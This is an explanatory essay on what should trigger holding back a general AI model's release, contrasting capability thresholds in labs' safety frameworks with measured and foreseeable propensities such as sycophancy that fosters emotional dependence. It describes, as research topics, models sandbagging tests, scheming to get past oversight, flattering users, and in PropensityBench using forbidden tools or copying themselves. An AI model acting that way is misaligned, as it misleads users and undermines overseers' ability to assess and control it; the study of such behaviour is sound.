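# Foreseeable Propensities and Demonstrated Capabilities as Triggers for Releasing General AI Models

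## What capability, propensity and foreseeability mean

A general AI model is one that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products. The same model may write code for a bank, summarise contracts for a law firm and run a chat app in which people talk about their divorces. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines a "general-purpose" model as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of downstream systems. Nobody, including the developer, has a full list of what people will use such a model for.

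Release, or deployment, means making a model or an update to one available to users. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, describe the decision as a risk assessment in two parts: whether the model is safe to deploy at all, and which guardrails the deployment needs. A trigger is a finding that obliges the developer to hold the release, restrict it or add safeguards. (The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act, has a narrower use for the word. In the Code's chapter on safety, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "trigger points" are moments for running extra, lighter tests.)

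Developers mostly base release triggers on what a model can do. If testers find that a model gives real help with building a biological weapon, the developer stops or changes the release. But some harms require no unusual skill. A chatbot can flatter a lonely person every evening until that person stops calling friends. This flattery is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If it goes far enough, it leads to emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support to a degree that harms other relationships or daily life. Deciding whether a developer can reasonably foresee such a tendency before release, and should have to act on it, requires distinguishing between capability, propensity and foreseeability.

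### Can do and tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when testers try hard to bring it out. This process, called elicitation, covers clever prompting, access to tools and even further training. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way in given circumstances, when it could behave otherwise. A model that knows no Welsh therefore has no propensity to avoid Welsh. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it "tends" to do. "Propensity" describes actions and implies nothing about motives.

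Capability and propensity require different evidence. A capability test looks for the best the model can do, so one clean success can be enough to demonstrate the capability. A propensity is a frequency, so one flattering reply shows only that the frequency of flattery is above zero. To learn more, a tester needs many carefully chosen conversations.

Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice when testing a model. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives truthfulness as an example. A truthful model must both know the facts and report what it knows, so a rising truthfulness score may mean only that the model knows more. Propensity can also hide capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will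 therefore do worse on persuasion tasks than its skill would allow. A tester who does not overcome that reluctance will underrate the capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also note that more capability generally means more success, while too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. For example, a model that agrees with everything is a problem, but so is one that never agrees with anyone. This makes it harder to set a limit on agreeableness than on weapons knowledge.

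### Where the distinction came from

The distinction between capability and propensity entered discussions of release through work on catastrophes, which has shaped how people use it. Shevlane and colleagues were writing about extreme risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply capabilities harmfully, and called the second kind of test alignment evaluation. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves.

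Under that rule, a finding about capability triggers concern about a model. The developer then needs evidence about the model's propensities as part of the assurance required before release. This order makes sense for bioweapons. But it doesn't clearly cover a model with unremarkable capabilities and a harmful propensity, and emotional dependence was far from the paper's subject.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, also concentrates on catastrophe. It traces a system's effects on the world back to its behaviours, and those behaviours to its capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it. It distinguishes absolute capabilities, which are what a system could do given any affordances at all, from contextual capabilities, which are what it could do right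 now, and reachable capabilities, which also include what it could gain from its current position. A model without internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual capability. Propensity is the tendency to express one behaviour over another. The paper's example is GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which usually refused requests for harmful content even though users could get it to produce such content by finding a way round its training (a "jailbreak").

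The term "propensity" was later extended to everyday tendencies. CeSIA lists sycophancy, honesty and bias as propensities to test for, alongside power-seeking. The EU Code lists propensities and capabilities separately as sources of risk. Manipulation appears on both lists, as a capability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and as an example of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Romero and colleagues cite the Code as a reason for measuring propensities, and their test battery covers 28 of them, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism but nothing called sycophancy.

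### Behaviour and effect

A propensity is a fact about what a model does, and it doesn't determine how much harm people suffer as a result. A model might try to manipulate people often but clumsily and change nobody's mind, or it might try rarely and succeed nearly every time. A model's efficacy is how far its attempts at influence change what people believe or do, and it must be measured separately, with human subjects.

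Much of the vocabulary blurs the distinction between a model's behavior and its effect on people. When Shevlane and colleagues list persuasion among the dangerous capabilities, they describe a model that is effective at shaping people's beliefs, so the capability includes that effect. Sycophancy is a behavior that a reader can spot in a transcript without knowing what became of the user. Emotional dependence is a condition of the user that may take weeks to develop, and no single reply contains it. A developer can therefore hope to measure sycophancy before release, but needs other evidence about people to judge whether it will lead to dependence.

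### The rate in use

The frequency that matters for a release is the one that users will meet, and that depends on the users as well as on the model. Divide all use into contexts, such as coding, homework and emotional conversation. Then the overall rate of a behaviour is

$$R = \sum_c s_c \, r_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of use that falls in context $c$ (the shares add up to 1) and $r_c$ is how often the behaviour occurs in that context.

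Suppose a model flatters users harmfully in 0.1% of conversations about ordinary tasks, which make up 98% of all conversations, and in 10% of emotional conversations, which make up the other 2%. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| | Ordinary tasks | Emotional conversations | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the behaviour | 0.1% | 10% | |
| Mix at release | 98% | 2% | 0.298% |
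| Mix after emotional use doubles | 96% | 4% | 0.496% |
| Mix in a test set with no emotional conversations | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

The true rate is about 0.3%, three times the 0.1% the developer infers from the test. Over a million conversations, that means 2,980 cases instead of the expected 1,000, and 2,000 of those 2,980 involve the small group who came to talk about their feelings. If that group's share doubles, the overall rate rises by two thirds even though the model has not changed, and rerunning the old test still gives 0.1%.

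The test is a valid measure of ordinary tasks, but its result can't be assumed to carry over to a different mix of use. A bigger test of the same kind would be more precise but have the same limitation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that if testers and users draw their prompts from different distributions, a spotless test result puts no upper limit on harm in use unless something links the two distributions. The harm may come entirely from prompts that testers rarely try. Kaur adds that a harm rate depends on how testers elicit the behaviour, what they count as harm and how they sample, as well as on the model, so it can change while the model stays the same.

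A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the mix at release would contain about 20 emotional ones and perhaps two harmful replies among them, which testers could easily miss. A developer who already suspects that emotional conversations are the problem can test 200 of those instead and expect around 20 harmful replies, but a developer without that suspicion wouldn't know to run this test. The formula then gives the rate of such replies in overall use, which is their rate in the test multiplied by emotional conversations' share of use.

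Developers with an existing product can also estimate the share of use in each context from past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply in each, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. The sample already reflects the mix of use, so nobody has to draw up a list of contexts.

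The mix of conversations, however, predates the new model. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly and only the conversations had changed, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. That is decent for a forecast of this kind, and it suggests that usage did not change drastically between one GPT-5 release and the next. They warn against expecting the same after a big change in what a model offers. A new voice mode or long-term memory might attract users whose conversations are missing from the old logs.

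To measure a capability, testers look for the most a model can do under conditions they set themselves. The result holds whether one user in ten or one in ten million will ever ask for it. I suspect this is a good part of why release rules developed around capabilities.

### What a developer could have expected

A behaviour or harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have expected that kind of behaviour or harm from what could be known before release. This is a working definition, and courts and legislators have their own tests, which differ between areas of law. Under this definition, the developer need not have predicted how often the behaviour or harm would occur, or which user would be involved. Anything learned from the harm itself is excluded. Information the developer could have found before release counts even if the developer chose not to look for it.

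Shevlane and colleagues say that it is impossible, before deployment, to fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complex environment. That is surely right, but much can still be foreseeable. For example, a landlord who leaves a stair unlit can foresee that someone may fall without knowing who or when.

For a harm like emotional dependence, there are three things to foresee: that some people will use the model for emotional support, that the model will tend to flatter them when they do, and that the flattery will hurt some of them. The AI Act's definitions cover the first and third. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is about what people will do with a system, and the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and on society, among other things. (It also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which fits poorly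 with a harm that needs no advanced capability.) Neither definition includes the model's own tendency, which is also the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because much of the evidence lies in how the developer trained the model.

### Three candidate triggers

Three different findings could therefore oblige a developer to act before release:

1. A demonstrated capability: tests show that the model can do something dangerous.
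2. A measured propensity: tests show that the model does something harmful too often in the circumstances tested.
3. A foreseeable propensity: what could be known before release gave good reason to expect a harmful tendency, whether or not anyone tested for it.

Two hypothetical models show the difference between capability and propensity. The first is better at changing people's minds than any earlier model when testers instruct it to, but it manipulates almost nobody in ordinary use. The second, an update to an existing chatbot, scores the same as its predecessor on every capability test but flatters people far more, mostly when they are upset.

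A capability trigger stops the persuasive model and lets the flattering one through. Stopping the persuasive model can be justified even though it behaves well in ordinary use, because that good behaviour is an average over ordinary contexts. A company could put the same model into a sales app with instructions to close the deal at any cost, and it might then use its persuasive capability very often. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* makes the related argument that system prompts, the standing instructions a company places ahead of the user's messages, can change a system's behaviour enough to warrant a new audit. Anyone who finds the right instructions can use the persuasive model's capability, whereas the flattering model can cause harm even when no customer has bad intentions.

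A measured-propensity trigger would probably allow the release of the persuasive model. Whether it allows the release of the flattering model depends on the test set. If the tests include emotional conversations, they show a tenfold or hundredfold difference between contexts, and the developer has to respond. If the tests leave those conversations out, the developer measures 0.1% and releases the model. A drawback of relying on this trigger alone is that a developer who tests less finds less to act on.

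If nobody has run the right test, only a foreseeable-propensity trigger covers the flattering model, and only if there was already reason to expect flattery, such as a training method that rewarded pleasing the user or complaints about the previous version. But this trigger can apply too broadly. Researchers have described so many bad tendencies that a critic could find an advance warning for almost any failure, and a developer who had to hold a release for each of them would never release anything. The trigger needs a standard for how strong the advance reasons must be, and unlike the other two, it doesn't provide a test score to debate.

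## How capability thresholds decide a release

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that make a model's release depend on what it can do. The frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same procedure. Developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, test whether a new model has any of them, and use the results to decide on safeguards and release. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes this procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

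### From a route to harm to a decision

Developers and outside experts first identify a route to harm. For example, they work out how people without specialist training might carry out a biological attack and where those people would normally get stuck. If the obstacle is laboratory skill, a model that can talk a beginner through laboratory work removes it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds called critical capability levels. DeepMind sets them by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it.

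Capability testing depends on foresight from the beginning. Testers check whether a model can help someone make bioweapons because somebody expected that misuse. A way of causing harm that nobody has described will have no threshold or test.

A capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do to reach it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has a similar tier and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model with a slightly weaker one and conclude every time that it added little.

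Testing usually begins with the evidence that is easiest to gather. According to the Forum's report, testers have good grounds to stop there if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that the developer already judged safe. Otherwise, they check whether the model can remove the specific obstacles that experts identified. In the most direct test, novices attempt a simulation of the dangerous steps with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

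The reliability of these tests depends on elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which has since been replaced, gave unusually detailed instructions for this. Testers had to use versions of the model without harmlessness training, because a refusal can hide an ability. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, including further training, expert prompts and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

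Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the developer needs a safety margin. Suppose, for simplicity, that capability were a single number. Let $\hat{c}$ be the best performance that testers elicited, $e$ the extra that more skilful elicitation could add today, and $g$ the growth to expect before the next round of tests. The model is safely below a threshold $T$ if

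$$\hat{c} + e + g < T$$

Testers observe only $\hat{c}$ and have to guess the other two. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that its techniques could not confidently predict how large its buffer was. Developers therefore use rougher margins. DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model can reach the critical level between two assessments. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. OpenAI has done the same with models, without direct evidence that they had crossed one.

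A capability trigger can apply before a capability has been demonstrated. For weapons capabilities, developers already accept that a serious possibility is enough to require safeguards, even though the safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users.

Under DeepMind's framework, a model that stays below every threshold can be released without further safeguards. If a model reaches one, DeepMind adds protections such as monitoring and blocking jailbreaks, and an internal body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For critical levels, DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. The internal body can consider whether a rival's model already offers the same capability with weaker protections. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added enough mitigations.

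Anthropic's rule changed the most in 2026. Its 2025 policy committed the company to restricting deployment if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The company still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, and it remains free to pause at any other time. On 30 November 2026, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

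### The argument from inability

A developer who releases a model because it is below the threshold relies on an argument from inability:

1. This harm requires a certain capability.
2. Under elicitation at least as strong as any user could manage, the model does not show that capability.
3. Therefore the model will not cause the harm, whatever it tends to do and whoever uses it.

If a model cannot do something, the earlier formula for the rate in use has $r_c = 0$ in every context, so $R = 0$ for every mix of users. No propensity test can offer a similar guarantee. DeepMind applies this argument when it accepts models below its thresholds because they should lack the capabilities that a severe scenario requires.

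Testers worry most about the second premise. Elicitation can be too weak. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but attackers could use both techniques. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the areas that needed more research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

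A test result can also go out of date. New prompting methods and further training can later raise a model's performance, and new tools can make a harmless model part of a dangerous system. One condition for OpenAI's highest weapons tier is that a model connected to equipment can complete the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A model that can't do this in a chat window might be able to when connected to an automated laboratory.

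As models improve, developers eventually can't justify a release by arguing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Under its current policy, Anthropic expects the safety case for models in high-stakes settings to rely at first on what they cannot do, and later probably to need other support, including evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. DeepMind also considers propensities when it assesses misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In both frameworks, though, a capability has to reach a threshold before propensity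 affects the release decision.

The first premise fails for harms such as emotional dependence, which don't require any capability that a new model might lack. For these harms, no amount of elicitation will show that a model is safe.

### Hostile users and lonely users

Capability thresholds suit weapons and cyberattack risks because a hostile user supplies the intent. Someone who wants to build a weapon will rephrase a refused request until it works, and cares about the model's best answer rather than its typical one. Strong elicitation approximates this behavior fairly well. A low propensity to help gives little protection against such a user, who may need only one answer. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, since $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$.

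DeepMind says its tests for misuse must be conservative because outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. It doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does to automate AI research, so there it may also rely on evidence of its own progress. How hard testers should try to elicit a capability depends on who will use the model. By the same reasoning, a test for dependence should imitate a user who makes no effort at elicitation, such as someone who types three sentences about a divorce and reads the reply.

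Strong elicitation would show only that the model can flatter people when told to, which any competent chatbot can do. Every model would meet a threshold set at that level. A higher threshold, set at extraordinary persuasive skill, would miss a model that flatters clumsily but constantly. Neither threshold would distinguish the flattering update described earlier from its better-behaved predecessor.

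Such an update might not get a full test. DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and only if the change could undermine the original case for release. Anthropic's 2025 policy required new comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The officer in charge could also order tests at any time. These rules are a sensible way to save effort when the concern is weapons, but a change in a chatbot's manner can leave its benchmark scores unchanged.

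The usual safeguards fit dependence poorly too. A developer can verify users, ban accounts and block jailbreaks, but a lonely person who likes a flattering reply isn't bypassing any safeguard. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Dependence develops separately in thousands of people, so the total harm could be large without any single identifiable incident.

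Capabilities such as better memory, a convincing voice or greater persuasive skill could plausibly make users more dependent on a chatbot, so a developer adding them has a reason to reassess the chatbot's effects on lonely users. Testing these capabilities also helps to estimate how much damage a bad tendency could do.

### Persuasion in the laboratories' frameworks

The frameworks come closest to addressing these harms in their treatment of persuasion and manipulation. Three laboratories have taken different approaches, and two of them now have separate frameworks for their own safety policy and for legal compliance.

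| Framework | Version | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Not a tracked category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Named risk without defined tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | Exploratory critical capability level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | No threshold |
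| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | First published December 2025 | Named risk |

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion. The next version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped it and kept three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the new rules, a capability qualified for tracking only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits some of these criteria poorly because its effects are hard to measure and often build up slowly. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse.

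Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the clearer risk categories while others raised concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address many of the risks better than testing beforehand.

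That argument works well for influence operations, because one propaganda post looks much like any other piece of writing, while hundreds of accounts requesting variations on it can reveal a campaign. It is much weaker for dependence. Monitoring may show that users are becoming dependent, but by then they already rely on the model, and there is no campaign organiser to ban. OpenAI's definition of the risk also centres on "strategic distortion" of human behaviour, with elections and influence operations as its examples, whereas a chatbot can make someone dependent without anyone planning it.

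In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind moved in the other direction by announcing a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can manipulate people well enough to change their beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional severe harm. A company representative told Axios that the new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). By March 2026, Google DeepMind was measuring models' propensity to manipulate as well as their efficacy at it (Google DeepMind, 2026).

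The threshold still concerns capability, and DeepMind places it under misuse, so it would probably miss the flattering update. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels, for harms that are significant but not severe, to its weapons and misalignment thresholds. It added none for manipulation, where a lower level might have brought the framework closer to covering everyday harm. DeepMind also recommends against costly security measures for manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself, though the slow pace is less reassuring when the person affected doesn't notice the harm.

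Neither version of Anthropic's policy discussed here includes a persuasion threshold. In a footnote to the 2025 version, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The 2026 thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. However, Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, covers harmful manipulation.

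### How much a threshold can settle

The best reason to use capability thresholds is that a developer can set them before it has a finished model and a launch date. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who first developed such policies, describes them as "forcing functions". A company that has publicly called a capability unsafe without certain protections has a strong reason to build those protections in time. A positive result is also harder to dismiss than a judgment about whether a reply was kind or sycophantic, which people can argue about for weeks. If novices can complete a simulated attack only with the model's help, the developer has to explain that result.

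The decision that follows leaves more room for argument. OpenAI says it makes a holistic judgement about whether a model has reached a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research, conceding that the old version had been difficult to apply. The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework has improved but still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Anthropic has also moved away from firm commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

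Critics can fairly say that these thresholds miss harms from ordinary use. Defenders can reply that the thresholds were never meant to catch those harms, and that a framework for catastrophes would get worse if it tried to cover everything. DeepMind and Anthropic both say they address other harms elsewhere in their safety work, and Anthropic cites its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

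That division of labour is reasonable if the other work can also stop a release. A usage policy mostly restricts what users do, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they are lonely isn't breaking any rule. Researchers on societal impacts may well find that a new model makes such people worse off, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't require Anthropic to withhold a model for that reason.

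## How propensities are measured

To catch the flattering update before release, a developer would have to measure how often it flatters people. Propensity tests don't have a target result, such as the correct answer or working code that a capability test requires, so testers put the model in situations where it could behave well or badly and count how often it does each.

### Building a test

*Dangerous Propensity Evaluations*, another chapter of CeSIA's AI safety textbook, describes the basic design. The tester writes a situation in which the model is able to respond in several ways, each reflecting a different tendency. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a fatal flaw and mentions that they just quit their job to pursue it. The model can praise the plan, point out the flaw kindly or avoid giving an opinion. Any modern chatbot can do all three, so its choice is evidence of a tendency.

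A good test situation usually involves a trade-off. If a user's plan has a fatal flaw, for example, the model has to choose between pleasing the user and helping them. If the plan were excellent, an honest model and a flattering one would both praise it, and the tester could not tell them apart.

The tester then varies the surface details and keeps the underlying choice the same. The business plan becomes a novel or a wedding speech, and the user becomes older, ruder or more anxious. If the model flatters only anxious novelists, the tester has found something much narrower than a general tendency to flatter. Each version also needs several runs, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message differently each time. (Rare behaviours need far larger samples.)

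Finally, testers label the replies. There are often thousands, so they usually use another language model, called a judge. The judge follows a rubric that defines the behaviour and either labels each reply or gives it a score, which testers convert to a yes or no with a cut-off. Labelling is easy in a multiple-choice test, where the judge only has to identify which option the model picked. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this. Judging whether a reply to a grieving user is warm or sycophantic is much harder.

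### When incompetence looks like restraint

A test that counts successful manipulation combines how often a model tries with how good it is at it. If a model tries to manipulate in a share $q$ of conversations and succeeds in a share $k$ of its attempts, the tester observes

$$\text{rate of successful manipulation} = q \times k$$

In a hypothetical case, one model tries to persuade users in 40% of conversations and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, while another tries in only 4% but succeeds half the time. Both therefore persuade users in 2% of conversations. If an update makes the first model as persuasive as the second, it will succeed in 20% of conversations, although it tries no more often than before. A developer who took the original 2% as a sign that the first model rarely tries would have been badly wrong.

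The simplest solution is to make the task so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions for this reason. A tester can also give the model a tool that carries out the harmful act with a single command, or count attempts whether or not they succeed. Honesty tests need a similar precaution, because a model that repeats a false belief isn't lying. In its only propensity test, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of its own model, therefore counts a response as dishonest only when it contradicts something the model has learned.

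Testers can also make the opposite mistake and push a model so hard toward a behavior that they measure its capability instead of its propensity. *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations* raises this problem about experiments on scheming, in which a model hides its aims to get past human oversight. Researchers often told the models to pursue a goal strongly and made the details of the models' training very obvious. Scheming under those conditions shows that a model can scheme, but it is weak evidence that the model tends to.

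### A scale with two wrong ends

A simple count depends on the choice of questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to avoid this problem with item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human tests. It separates a property of the test-taker from the properties of each question, or item, so that results from different tests can go on one scale.

The standard model for capabilities is the logistic model:

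$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the AI system gets an item right. The system's capability is $\theta$, and the item's difficulty is $b$. The discrimination $a$, a positive number, sets how sharply this probability changes with the gap between capability and difficulty. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. A system whose capability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the probability of success always rises with capability.

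Since a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, the two-sided, or bilogistic, model gives each item an ideal band, from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a' r)^2}$$

Now $\theta$ is the system's position on a propensity scale. The band's half-width is $r = (b_u - b_l)/2$, and $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$ is the discrimination, adjusted so that narrow bands have steeper sides. The factor containing $\theta - b_l$ lowers the probability when the system has too little of the propensity, and the one containing $b_u - \theta$ lowers it when the system has too much. The denominator scales the curve so that it reaches exactly 1 in the middle of the band and stays close to 0.5 at the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, no level of the propensity is too high, and the formula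 becomes the ordinary capability model.

In one of the paper's test items, a model must choose a replacement for a broken-down car. The red car gets 19.2 miles per gallon, the blue one 14.9 and the yellow one 21.2, so yellow is the right answer. The colour scale runs from −3, an extreme preference for blue, to +3, an extreme preference for red. The band for this item is −2 to +2, which makes $r = 2$. Taking $a = 1$ gives $a' = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and a denominator of about 0.93. A model with a mild preference for red ($\theta = 1$) then picks the yellow car with probability $\sigma(4.95) \times \sigma(1.65) / 0.93 \approx 0.90$. The table compares this with an ordinary capability item of difficulty −2.

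| Position $\theta$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided model, band −2 to +2 | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |
| Logistic model, difficulty −2 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4.1 set the bands by applying a written rubric to each item. It gave this item the same limit on both sides, although the blue car is a much worse buy than the red one, so the bands are approximate. A band is still more informative than a single number. For example, an item where colour makes no difference and an item that only a perfectly neutral model gets right both have a midpoint of zero, but the first has an infinitely wide band and the second has a band of zero width.

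To place a model on the scale, the researchers gave it roughly 350 items and found the value of $\theta$ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They tested twelve models this way, each without a system prompt and with seven prompts that asked for different strengths of bias. GPT-4o's measured colour preference was −2.83 under the strongest instruction to favour blue, −0.76 with no instruction, and 2.85 under the strongest instruction to favour red. Most other models followed their instructions about as closely, though Nemotron's measured introversion hardly followed them.

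The method recovers biases that the researchers put in themselves, which is reassuring. The result also means that $\theta$ describes a model together with its instructions, so a developer who measures a model without a system prompt has not measured the companion app that another company will build on it.

### How much propensities add to prediction

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether propensities help predict how a model will do on a question. They trained one classifier on the question's demands for 18 kinds of capability, and another on those demands plus the question's propensity bands. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

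The main test used 360 questions, each with a supporting text, but half of the texts did not contain the answer. The relevant propensity was ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about. Adding propensities usually improved the AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03. For models with a neutral prompt, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.689 with ultracrepidarianism alone and to 0.693 with all four propensities in the study.

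The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that were not designed with propensities in mind. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had never seen, propensities added 0.019 (p = 0.0068). When it had already trained on questions from the same benchmarks, they added 0.0015, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The gains are small, but it is encouraging that they appear on unfamiliar benchmarks, because a release decision also requires predicting behaviour in unfamiliar use. Propensities are also hard to detect in exam questions, since capability should decide most of the answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but leave that to future work. They measured colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge),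 so the experiments provide no direct evidence that the method can predict flattery.

The October 2026 test battery from Romero and colleagues extends the method from four propensities to 28, in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Each propensity has a rubric with levels from −3 to +3 and a bank of test items. GPT-4o wrote all 8,376 items, many of them set in high-risk work such as financial advice or cybersecurity. Every item offers a sound option, a biased option and a distractor that is wrong for some other reason. Developers can now measure a propensity such as agreeableness without designing their own test, and can compare their models on the same scale.

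The battery is still largely untried. Romero and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to work out the band for each item without seeing the intended one. It matched both limits of the band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. Exact matches ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. They note that this check has no ground truth, because it and the items come from the same rubrics, and that it doesn't estimate any model's propensity. They also leave open whether a model's propensities stay stable over a conversation, which matters a great deal for emotional dependence.

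### Forbidden tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures models' actions rather than their answers to questions. It gives models simulated tools and records which ones they use. Its scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself, acquiring resources and dominating other AI agents.

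Each scenario gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and spell out the consequences of doing so. Because the tools do all the skilled work, a model that could never design a pathogen can still choose the harmful tool. The score therefore depends on capability about as little as any design could allow.

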